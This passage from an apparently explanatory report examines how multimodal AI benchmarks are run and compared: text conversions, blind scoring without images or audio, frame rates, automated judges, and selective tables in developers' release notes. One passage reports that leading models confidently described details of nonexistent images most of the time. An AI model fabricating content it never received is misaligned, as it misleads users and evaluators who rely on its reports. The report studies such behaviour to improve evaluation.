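| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 4 | 50.5 | 5 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9 | 5 | 53.1 | 3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5 | 6 | 42.6 | 6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 7 | 34.2 | 8 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.8 | 8 | 41.5 | 7 | 12.2 |

The table shows the top eight of the 14 models, in order of text-only score. All 14 improved, 11 of them by 10 to 20 points. A gain of this size makes sense, since a model that misidentifies the dish will also get its ingredients and preparation wrong.

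Chen and colleagues describe the drop in score from having to identify the subject as nearly the same for every model, which leaves the ranking broadly unchanged. The two newest Gemini models stay at the top and the weakest open-weight models stay at the bottom, but some models with similar scores change places. Claude Opus 4.8 falls from third to fifth, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 10.5 points to 1.4. GPT-4o overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6.

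Opus 4.8 may have gained so little because it tends to give less complete answers. In the version with images, it left out the content of 38.6% of the checks, compared with 32.6% for the older Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer of them. Naming the subject wouldn't help much with facts that a model leaves out for brevity or caution.

Nearly every GAMUT question could be rewritten as text because the difficult part was knowing about the subject, and the image only identified it. The text version is therefore a reasonable test of knowledge for text-only models, but it doesn't test whether smart glasses could recognise a dish in poor light, which is the first thing a wearer would need.

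### Transcripts of speech

Transcripts can work very well when a task depends only on what people said. Li and Shi asked models to write thorough reviews of 21 long recordings and papers, and checked each review against about 50 facts from the source. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the review directly from the recording or page images, it covered 65% of the facts on average. When it transcribed the source first and worked from the transcript, it covered 77%, and it made fewer unsupported claims in 18 of the 21 cases.

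Of the 362 facts missing from the model's direct reviews, 361 were in its transcripts, so it hadn't misheard the recordings. Li and Shi attribute the omissions to doing everything in one step, because asking for a transcript and a review in a single response usually didn't help, and neither did a larger reasoning budget. The study might favour the two-step method, because the same model produced both the transcripts and the reference from which the facts came. But the result held in the four cases where Li and Shi could use a different transcriber for the reference.

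A transcript can give a text-only model an advantage because the speech has already been turned into text. In Li and Shi's experiments, models without audio input reviewed recordings from transcripts and beat a model that had processed the sound directly. This result would show that the text-only models were better at understanding lectures only if the other model had also had the chance to work from a transcript.

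Removing the original source can also lead a model to fill in details from memory. When Claude reviewed a NASA paper from a transcript alone, it added a year and a report number to a reference to "Cotter". The details were correct, but they weren't in the paper.

None of this applies to questions about the sound itself, a distinction Li and Shi make when discussing the audio model Step-Audio-R1. Its developers regard reliance on text descriptions as a fault to correct. The model's tasks involve music and environmental sounds, where the answer depends on details that a transcript leaves out.

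### Coloured grids and rows of digits

The ARC-AGI puzzles are unusual because their text version loses no information. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the first two versions of the test, the puzzle files store each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour. People see the colours on a screen, while the standard prompts give language models the digits as text.

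The picture and the text still make different things easy. In a grid 30 cells wide, a person sees a vertical red line at a glance. In the text, the same line is a 2 repeated every 30 digits, and the model has to work out that these 2s are in the same column. But a model reading the text never confuses two colours or miscounts the cells because the picture is too small.

An experiment with arithmetic puzzles suggests that the text form can be far easier for models. According to Li and Shi, CrossMath tested Qwen3.5-Plus on the same grids as images and as text tables. The model scored 12.4 on the images and 92.8 on the tables, even though it could read the symbols in the images. CrossMath attributes the gap to a general weakness in reasoning from images. Li and Shi think the problem is specific to recovering a two-dimensional layout from pixels, which would explain why the same kind of model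 has no trouble with an image of a page of sentences. Their explanation fits the results for both puzzles and sentences better.

A high ARC-AGI score on puzzles given as digits is therefore good evidence that a model can infer abstract rules, which the puzzles are meant to test, but poor evidence that it could solve the same puzzles from a photograph of the screen. Comparisons with people need particular care because a person given 900 digits instead of a coloured grid would probably do much worse.

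### When the converted test is fair

A text version is a fair test of reasoning if a person could answer from it without the original and it leaves the difficult part of the task to the model. Text versions of contracts, lectures, chess positions and most GAMUT questions can meet both conditions. Text versions of damage in photographs and of sarcasm usually can't, because recognising the damage or sarcasm is the task.

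Meeting both conditions at once can be hard with floor plans. If a question asks how many windows are on the first floor, almost any text version either removes the need to count them from the drawing or leaves out the information needed to count them. A description that lists the windows in each room reduces the task to addition, while one that mentions only "several windows" makes it impossible.

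An evaluator can check a conversion by running several image-capable models on both versions. If their scores and order barely change, the text has probably kept what matters, and a text-only model's score can reasonably be compared with theirs. If scores rise sharply, as they did for the CrossMath grids, the conversion has removed some of the difficulty. If they fall, it has probably lost information or changed how the models respond. The check needs more than one model because an evaluator who tested only Grok on MultivationBench would have concluded that captions were a nearly perfect substitute, while one who tested only Phi-4 would have concluded that they were useless.

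Even after a successful check, the score from a converted test should keep its own label. "GDP.pdf, extracted text only" and "GDP.pdf, original file" are different tests, and a buyer who plans to upload scanned building plans needs the score from the second.

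## How much of a multimodal test can be answered without the picture or sound?

A text-only model can score well on a test of pictures or sounds even if nobody converts them into text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed every image from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, and gave the remaining text to three leading models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 45% and 50% of the questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. All three models accept images, but in this test they had only the text to work from, as a text-only model would.

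### Why blind answers are often right

The wording of a question can give away the answer. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item from the audio test MMAU that asks for the source of "the moo sound", which a model can identify as a cow without the recording.

The answer options can also narrow the choice. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding. The question asks for the color of a sidewalk, and the options are blue, green, gray and brown. Most sidewalks are gray, so a model could make a good guess without the image.

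Other questions depend on knowledge that the image doesn't supply. One MMMU question shows an amino acid and asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate. A model that knows biochemistry will choose the Krebs cycle without the picture. That answer shows real knowledge but doesn't test vision, and blind scores on such questions will probably rise as models learn more.

A model may also have learned the test itself, since many benchmarks are public and end up in training data. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a dataset's name raised accuracy significantly. They also trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It couldn't have memorized the held-out answers, so it must have learned patterns in how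 the test's makers wrote their questions and options.

### Removing one part of the question at a time

An evaluator can find out which part of a question a model relies on by asking the question four times with different parts missing. Zhang and colleagues did this with 14 models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro down to open-weight models with 3 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA (school science), MMMU and SEED-Bench.

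| Condition | Image | Question | Options | A high score suggests that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model can do the task as written |
| Image only | Yes | No | Yes | The picture points to one option |
| Text only | No | Yes | Yes | The model can answer blind |
| Options only | No | No | Yes | One option stands out by itself |

The prompt tells the model what is missing and asks for a single letter. Zhang and colleagues then sort each question into one of four types by comparing the model's chances of success in the four conditions:

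either is enough = min(image only, text only) − options only

mostly image = image only − max(text only, options only)

mostly text = text only − max(image only, options only)

needs both = full question − max(image only, text only)

Suppose models answer a question correctly 25% of the time from the options alone, 30% from the image, 75% from the text and 80% from all three together. The four values are 5, −45, 45 and 5, so the question relies mostly on the text. A question about the color of the chair next to a blue couch would normally need both text and image, because the text identifies the chair and the image shows its color.

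Raw success rates are unreliable for a single question, since an AI model may guess correctly or misread a chart. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two sources of evidence. They first estimate how much information about the answer is in the image, in the text, and in the two together. They then fit a statistical model to the 14 AI models' answers. This statistical model is similar to the one behind the Epoch index but has separate abilities for images, text and their combination. The fit stays closer to the first estimate when that estimate is clear.

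To check the method, they had people answer 1,000 questions from each benchmark with either the image or the question text hidden. A condition counted as sufficient if most of its five participants answered correctly. The question type assigned by the method matched the human results for 61.3% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method, 41.5% for a direct comparison of raw success rates and 25% for random choice.

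These percentages measure how well the method classifies questions, not how many questions a model can answer without the picture or sound. At 61.3% agreement, the method puts many questions in the wrong group, so it is safer for describing a whole benchmark than for deleting individual questions. Part of the disagreement may come from the human standard, because a model with more chemistry knowledge may easily answer a question that most people can't answer without its diagram.

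### Attempts to filter out blind answers

MMMU-Pro was an early attempt to solve this problem by removing MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. Scores with images have since reached about 80%. Asadi and colleagues measured 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Artificial Analysis reported about the same for MiniMax-M3 in June 2026. The newest flagship models probably score higher.

The blind scores of 45% to 50% show that the filter's effect didn't last. A filter can remove only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer without the image, and later models can answer more because they know more and may have trained on the test. Asadi and colleagues therefore filtered again, using the three models they wanted to compare. They deleted every question that any of the three had answered correctly without its image, then recalculated the scores with images on the rest. They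 did the same for MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, and MicroVQA, which uses microscope images.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
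| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

The three tests have similar blind scores but very different scores after filtering. On MMMU-Pro, the models still got about 70% of the remaining questions right, so they were clearly using the images. On MicroVQA, they fell to roughly 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. A high blind score therefore shows that a test's ordinary score can't establish whether a model uses the pictures it is given, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores them.

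Filtering removed about three quarters of each test, but this doesn't mean three quarters of the questions were faulty. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Filtering also reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, but the new gap of 1.1 points on 428 questions is well within the margin of error.

The most striking finding in *Mirage* is that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their scores across six tests when they had no images. Guessing inflates this figure too. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its MMMU-Pro score, but pure guessing would have kept a third of it. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above chance with images and 23 points above chance without them, so it kept 45% of its advantage over guessing.

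MMStar, another filtered test, seems to have held up better, though only against weaker models. Its makers removed questions that language models could answer without the image, leaving 1,500. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on it with and without images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were on average exactly as accurate without the image, but on more than half of those, all three were wrong both times. The researchers also shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times to estimate how many such ties would arise by chance, and the average was 17.0%. The remaining 3.2 points came mainly from mathematics and science questions, where knowledge can most easily replace an image.

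### How models react to a missing image

A model that points out the missing image gets a low blind score, so its results seem to depend more on images than those of a model that guesses. In Degtiarev and colleagues' blind run, 67.5% of GPT-5-nano's responses contained no readable answer, compared with 1.1% for the smallest model, Ristretto-3B. Gemini 3 Pro's low blind scores could have a similar cause.

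Many models don't mention that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, and the leading models confidently described details of them over 60% of the time on average. When given the extra instructions common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

The prompt also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects than when they sent the question without mentioning the missing image. Zhang and colleagues also told models that there was no image, so their results may underestimate how well models can answer without one. An evaluator who wants to know how much of an ordinary score could come from text should remove the image without changing the prompt.

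### Blind answers in audio and video tests

Audio tests have the same weakness. Foo and colleagues tested eight open models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings.

| Test | With audio | Without audio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% |

Without audio, the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores, and 29% to 45% of the points they had scored above chance. Speech questions depended most on the recording. On MMAU-Pro's 1,047 questions about other sounds, the models scored 44.5% with audio and 41.6% without it, so those scores are almost no evidence that the models can hear.

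Some evaluators replace the recording with silence instead of removing it. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) reports an average score of 49.8% on MMAU's smaller test set with 30 seconds of silence. Foo and colleagues avoid this method because silence itself can change a model's answers. Leaving the audio out is also closer to what a text-only model receives.

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into fragments. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, it failed on every fragment for just 3.0% to 4.2%. They conclude that most questions need only a short piece of the recording. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a model that guessed separately on five fragments would get at least one right about 76% of the time.

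A model answering without the audio can outscore another model that has it. On the medical audio test in *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.1% without the recordings and 60.5% with them, while Audio Flamingo 3 scored only 24.1% with them. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) found that the text-only models it tested beat Qwen-Audio-Chat on both MMAU and MMAR. It recommends comparing audio models with a text-only model instead of with random choice.

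Asadi and colleagues ran the same control on two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. On both, each of the four models scored more points without the video than the video added.

A test can largely prevent correct blind answers by asking for free-form responses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) introduces 522 questions about images and silent videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. It answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts, and most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers. Its blind accuracy was 11.7% on video questions and 2.4% on image questions. These results make the 10% blind accuracy assumed for HLE-Diamond's image questions look reasonable, although HLE has more multiple-choice questions and rewards specialist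 knowledge.

### When perception limits a strong model

Poor perception causes the opposite error, where a model that reasons well scores low because it misreads the picture. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. One question, for example, shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

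Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Each one also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The final 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The 73% is a share of mistakes, so it depends partly on how many of the questions are visual, and the best models made few mistakes on a single attempt.

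Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This may be because the model has already misread the picture and is reasoning from a wrong fact. Similarly, Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture didn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic. More reasoning effort usually raised scores slightly, but on questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 64% to 50% when its effort went up one step.

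Letting a model inspect the picture again can help more than letting it think for longer. Guo and colleagues ran some models inside coding agents, which can crop and enlarge an image. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%, though a typical question took more than 50 steps. The agents made fewer mistakes about which objects were present or which way they faced, but almost as many about depth, because enlarging a flat picture doesn't show how far away things are.

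The gaps between models and people are much larger on other tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. On 61.8% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), each of eight models failed in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, was the sole leader in 11 of the test's 21 visual abilities but ranked behind Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception.

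Some of these failures may come from errors in the tests. On 134 MMStar questions, every readable answer from the models in Degtiarev and colleagues' study was the same option, but the answer key listed a different one. These questions were most common in the perception categories. Models often make the same mistake, though, so a person would have to check each question before concluding that the key is wrong.

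### Comparing models when both errors are possible

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40.8% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, about the same as the 41.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. Their similar scores don't show that they reason equally well, because most failures on this test began with something the model hadn't seen or inferred correctly. On MedMosaic, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.1% without receiving any sound, so its score doesn't show that it could hear better than Audio Flamingo 3.

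An evaluator can separate these explanations by running an image-capable model three times: with the picture, without it, and with an accurate text version where one exists. If the first two scores are close, the test barely measures the model's vision. A much higher score with the text than with the picture suggests that the model has trouble perceiving the picture, as with the CrossMath grids.

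The most useful comparison for a text-only model is with the blind scores of models that accept images, meaning their scores when given only the text. Suppose a text-only model gets 48% on MMMU-Pro. That is 28 points below GPT-5.1's ordinary score but the same as its blind score, so the gap doesn't show that the text-only model is worse at reasoning.

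## How are audio, video and generated media compared when few models support them?

Few leading models accept audio or video, and fewer still output anything but text, so evaluators have little to compare. They can give every model the same requests and count each missing modality as a failure, or they can compare only the few models that support the modality, often using scores that one of the developers published.

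### Scoring whether the right kind of output appears

Meta's Modality Maturity Index gives every model the same 893 prompts, which cover text, images, audio, video and documents. The request and the expected answer can each include up to three modalities, and 475 prompts have one modality in each. One prompt attaches an image of an omelet recipe and asks the model to talk the user through the steps, so the expected answer is audio. Another asks for an explanation of colliding tectonic plates with a diagram and a video simulation. Patel and colleagues told the writers of the initial prompts to make the right modality clear without naming it, to test whether a model would choose it.

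The benchmark has two scores. The MMI Value grades the content of an answer against a list of criteria. The Modality Presence Score records only whether the right kinds of output appeared. For each prompt, it combines two ratios:

precision = expected modalities returned ÷ all modalities returned

recall = expected modalities returned ÷ all modalities expected

presence score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

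Suppose a prompt calls for text and a video, and the model returns only text. Precision is 100%, recall is 50% and the presence score is 66.7, whether or not the text is correct. Extra text, such as a sentence explaining a picture, never lowers precision.

The first four columns of figures below are published results. The last is a recalculation from them.

| Model | Presence score | Recall | Prompts with every expected modality | Failed prompts | Recall on the remaining prompts |
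|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 33.8% | 31.0% | 30.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 25.4% | 20.3% | 8.2% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 23.6% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 15.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 14.5% | 11.3% | 37.0% | 23.0% |

Precision was above 99% for all five models, so their low scores come almost entirely from outputs that never appeared.

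Because failed prompts count as zero, dividing recall by the share of prompts that went through gives the average recall on those prompts. For Claude, this is 14.5 ÷ (1 − 0.370), or 23.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.6, so most of that lead came from accepting more kinds of input. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro more than doubles, from 10.2 points to 22.7. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five models to return images of its own.

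The recalculated figures still aren't directly comparable, because each model accepted a different set of prompts. Many of the prompts Gemini accepted include audio or video, while most of those Claude accepted don't. A fair comparison would need each model's results on the prompts that all five accepted.

The mix of prompts also limits the score of a model that outputs only text. Of the 249 prompts with text-only input and one expected output, only 51 call for text output. A model that answered all 249 in text would have a recall of 20.5%, close to Claude's 23.0% on the prompts it accepted.

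Some failures may have had nothing to do with modality, because Patel and colleagues also counted a prompt as failed if the model's API kept returning errors or timing out. This may partly explain why Claude failed on more prompts than GPT-5.4, although they list the same supported inputs for both.

### Links and generation tools

The benchmark's default standard counts links to existing media, which suits some requests better than others. A link to the recording is the right answer when someone asks for an interview with a real person, because a generated video would be fake. But a request to remove the people from a holiday photo requires an edited image. The presence score gives credit for a link in both cases because it doesn't check what the link leads to.

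The models earned all their video credit and much of their image credit by returning links. No model returned audio or a link to it, so all five had zero recall on audio. Scores can also depend heavily on how files are detected. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's credit for documents came from a fallback check, in which a Gemini model read the response and found files that the automatic checks had missed.

The second experiment, with generation tools, produced far more outputs to grade. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 could each call the same three Google generators, one each for images, speech and video. Excluding documents, for which there was no tool, the models produced 76% of the expected outputs. Each model called the tools on between 189 and 502 of the 893 prompts.

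The MMI Values were 0.51 for Gemini, 0.36 for Claude and 0.29 for GPT-5.4. On images alone, they were 0.78, 0.46 and 0.39, respectively. All three models could call the same image generator, so much of the difference probably comes from how often each model called it and what it asked for. Patel and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because the generators and the automated judge were all Google models, and the judge might have favored outputs from its own family.

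### How often the automated judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Patel and colleagues had people mark 1,499 of these outputs as correct or incorrect without seeing the criteria. They counted the judge as marking an output correct only if it rated every criterion as fully met. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8% of the outputs, with agreement ranging from 66.5% for images to 74.4% for video.

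The 70.8% agreement overstates how well the two sides matched, because each marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct and they would have agreed about half the time by chance. A standard correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. This gives (70.8 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or roughly 0.4, close to the published figure of 0.41. Letting the judge mark outputs correct without every criterion being fully met raised agreement to 73.2% at most.

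Some disagreements were plain mistakes by the judge, such as accepting a 30-second recording as 20 seconds long. A more systematic problem was that when a prompt asked for an edit, the judge often accepted a picture that people rejected because it no longer matched the original. The rules for writing criteria probably contributed. Graders had to be able to judge each criterion from the output alone, so no criterion could cover whether an edited photo still showed the same living room. A model that ignores a user's photo and generates an attractive new one could therefore score too well.

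### What developers' release notes leave out

Patel and colleagues examined the benchmark tables in developers' recent release notes for leading models. They found that almost all the tables omit at least one modality and that none includes a test requiring output across several modalities.

A missing modality in a release note is hard to interpret. The model may not support it, the developer may not have tested it, or the results may have been poor. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* that developers often don't measure a modality if its tests are hard to set up.

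Developers that cover every type of input may still compare their model with different models in different tables. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares Alibaba's model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on audio and on video with sound. For text and for images or silent video, it compares the model only with another Alibaba model. These tables don't show how the model's vision compares with any competitor's.

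### Two models and eight tests

With so few competitors, the choice of tests can decide which model appears to lead. Alibaba's launch chart for Qwen3.5-Omni, reproduced by The Decoder, showed five tests of video with sound, while the technical report has eight. In the table, Plus is the larger of the two Qwen versions in the report.

| Test | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | In the launch chart |
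|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | 84.6 | 82.7 | Yes |
| WorldSense | 62.8 | 65.5 | Yes |
| AVUT | 85.0 | 85.6 | Yes |
| Qualcomm IVD | 68.5 | 66.2 | Yes |
| Omni-Cloze | 64.8 | 57.2 | Yes |
| AV-SpeakerBench | 71.3 | 75.1 | No |
| Video-MME with audio | 83.7 | 89.0 | No |
| OmniGAIA | 57.2 | 68.9 | No |

Gemini leads on all three tests that the chart leaves out. Qwen wins three of the five tests in the chart and leads by an average of 1.7 points across those five, but it trails by an average of 1.5 points across all eight. Alibaba had a reason to show OmniGAIA separately, because it tests tool use, but the other two omitted tests are ordinary tests of understanding.

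The technical report's wording also favors the developer's own model. It calls Qwen's performance "superior" on the audio test MMAU, where Qwen leads by 1.1 points, and "comparable" on MMAR, where it trails by 3.7. Some of Qwen's leads are too large for wording or selection to explain. In Cantonese speech recognition, for example, its error rate was 1.95%, compared with 13.40% for Gemini.

Alibaba's next report, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), compares slightly more models. Its audio tables list five, but two are Alibaba's, and only three of the five have a result on LVOmniBench, a test of long videos with sound. Its text and tables also disagree in places. On OmniEchoBench, for example, the new model scores 43.9 in the table and 41.7 in the text. If more outside evaluators ran these tests, they would probably catch more such errors.

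Audio has some independent benchmarks. *AHELM* (2025) compares models that accept audio across ten aspects of performance. It also tests a pipeline in which a speech recognizer passes a transcript to a text model. If the pipeline does as well as models that receive the sound, the dataset mostly tests the words spoken. Removing the recording wouldn't reveal this, because a question can be impossible to answer without the recording and still depend only on what someone said.

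### How frame rate, resolution and soundtrack change the task

Scores also depend on how much of a video each model receives. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos, each with four related questions, and each question has eight options. It discourages lucky guesses by making most of the credit depend on answering the whole group correctly. In groups that test one skill, the score is the square of the share of correct answers, so two out of four earns 25%. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake don't count. Human experts scored 90.7, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4.

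The evaluators used each model's recommended or maximum number of frames:

| Model | Frames | With subtitles or audio | Frames only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | Up to 512 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 1 per second | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 37.0 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | Up to 64 | 30.6 | 20.7 |

Limits in GPT-5's API held it to 50 frames per video. The videos average 10.4 minutes, so that is about one frame every 12.5 seconds. GPT-5 beats Qwen by 6.4 points when Qwen gets 64 frames, but loses by 2.1 points when Qwen gets 512. GPT-5's score is a reasonable measure of what a customer could get through that API, but it may understate how well the model understands video.

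The column for subtitles or audio also combines two tasks. Models that accept sound received the soundtrack, and the others received written subtitles. Gemini 3 Pro gained 11.2 points from the soundtrack, and GPT-5 gained 10.6 points from subtitles. *Video-MME-v2* suggests that sound adds information beyond the words, but no model took the test both ways, so these results don't show whether the soundtrack helps more than subtitles.

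Models can do very well by reading subtitles instead of hearing the audio. The system in *SleuthVLM* (2026) reads the official subtitles as a timed transcript. It answered 62.0% of the same benchmark's questions correctly, slightly more than the 61.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, which received the audio. The value of other information about the soundtrack depends on the test. Adding captions that describe the audio raised accuracy by 18.7 points on 193 questions from WorldSense but didn't change it on 85 from OmniVideoBench.

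The same model can score differently under different settings. *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores for one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the original Video-MME and found a range of 19.5 points. The papers reporting these scores typically claimed improvements of 2 to 5 points.

The number of frames was one of the largest causes of score differences in their own tests. Raising it from 4 to 128 increased the model's Video-MME score from 50.0% to 65.5%. It also reversed the ranking of two models averaged across several benchmarks. InternVL3.5-4B led Qwen3-VL-4B by 52.3 to 48.7 with four frames but trailed by 58.4 to 61.1 with 128.

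Scores also depended on whether a model received a video file or separate images. Some models process the two differently, including Qwen2.5-VL, which merges neighboring frames in pairs when it receives a video. With 128 frames, it scored 68.0% on the benchmark MVBench from video files and 60.6% from separate images, but with four frames it scored higher from images. One popular program for running models converted videos into images without making this obvious, which changed scores by 4 to 6 points on some tests. Resolution made little difference, though Jahagirdar and colleagues tested it with only four frames.

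*Video-Index* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested Qwen3-VL-8B on dozens of video benchmarks and found that raising the frame rate from one frame every four seconds to two per second added a median of only 2.1 points. Higher resolution added a median of 3.0 points. The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because four frames from a 40-minute video leave gaps of about ten minutes, while the lowest rate in *Video-Index* leaves gaps of four seconds. Extra frames probably help a lot when the model is missing whole scenes and much less after that.

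*Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of sampling depends on the dataset and the task, and recommends a standard method for each dataset. Jahagirdar and colleagues propose that every table of results come with an evaluation card listing the number of frames, how the evaluator selected them, the resolution, the file format and the software.

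A fixed frame count can't describe the input of a model that chooses its own video frames. *Qwen3.8-Omni* compares answering directly from a video with searching it for evidence as an agent. On LVOmniBench, the agent setup raised Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash from 63.3 to 73.6, and it overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 70.7 with the same setup. Gemini stayed ahead on the other two tests. Both models used Qwen Code, Alibaba's own harness, so Gemini might have gained more from a harness designed for it.

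### Comparing generated speech and video

Evaluators often grade synthetic speech by transcribing it with another model and counting the words that differ from the script. The result is a word error rate, and lower is better. It can be misleading as an average because a system may barely support some languages. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares speech in 20 languages from Qwen and from ElevenLabs, a company that specializes in synthetic voices:

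| Languages in the average | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Without Thai and Vietnamese | 1.9% | 3.2% |

ElevenLabs had error rates of about 74% in Thai and 73% in Vietnamese, so high that the version Alibaba tested probably didn't properly support either language. Those two languages account for most of its deficit in the 20-language average. In German and Spanish, the two systems differ by only about 0.1 and 0.2 points.

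A low error rate also shows that a transcriber can follow the speech easily, not that it sounds human. Alibaba ran the same check on the reference recordings in nine further languages, and Qwen's synthetic speech had a lower error rate than the recordings in all nine. In Hebrew, the rate was 7.9% for Qwen and 16.2% for the recordings. Speech that is easy to transcribe may be slower or more regular than natural speech. Alibaba separately measures how closely a cloned voice resembles the original speaker.

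Another AI model often judges generated video, so the judge's frame rate also matters. *LabInstruct* (2026) tests videos that show how to carry out laboratory procedures. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the average score rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 35.2 at eight. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. Wan 3.0, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0 were the top three in every run. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores, and a 30 from one judge may mean the same quality as a 35 from the other.

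Models that score generated videos aren't always more accurate when given more frames. *VideoScore2* (2025) describes a model trained for this task whose average accuracy fell from 44.4% at two frames per second to 40.0% at eight, perhaps because the extra frames were mostly repetitive. An evaluator has to test different frame rates for each scoring model.

### Why scores don't compare across modalities

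In a table with columns for text, images, audio and video, the columns usually contain different tasks, so a model may score highest in the column with the easiest questions rather than in its strongest modality.

*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni on 280 items. Gemini 3 Pro graded each answer from 0 to 5. The averages below combine the three models' scores.

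| Modality | Items | Examples of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 130 | Programming, mathematics, graduate-level science | 2.6 |
| Image | 50 | Reading charts, geometry | 2.8 |
| Audio | 50 | Birdsong, musical style, questions about speech | 3.4 |
| Video | 50 | Judging whether events in AI-generated clips are plausible | 3.6 |

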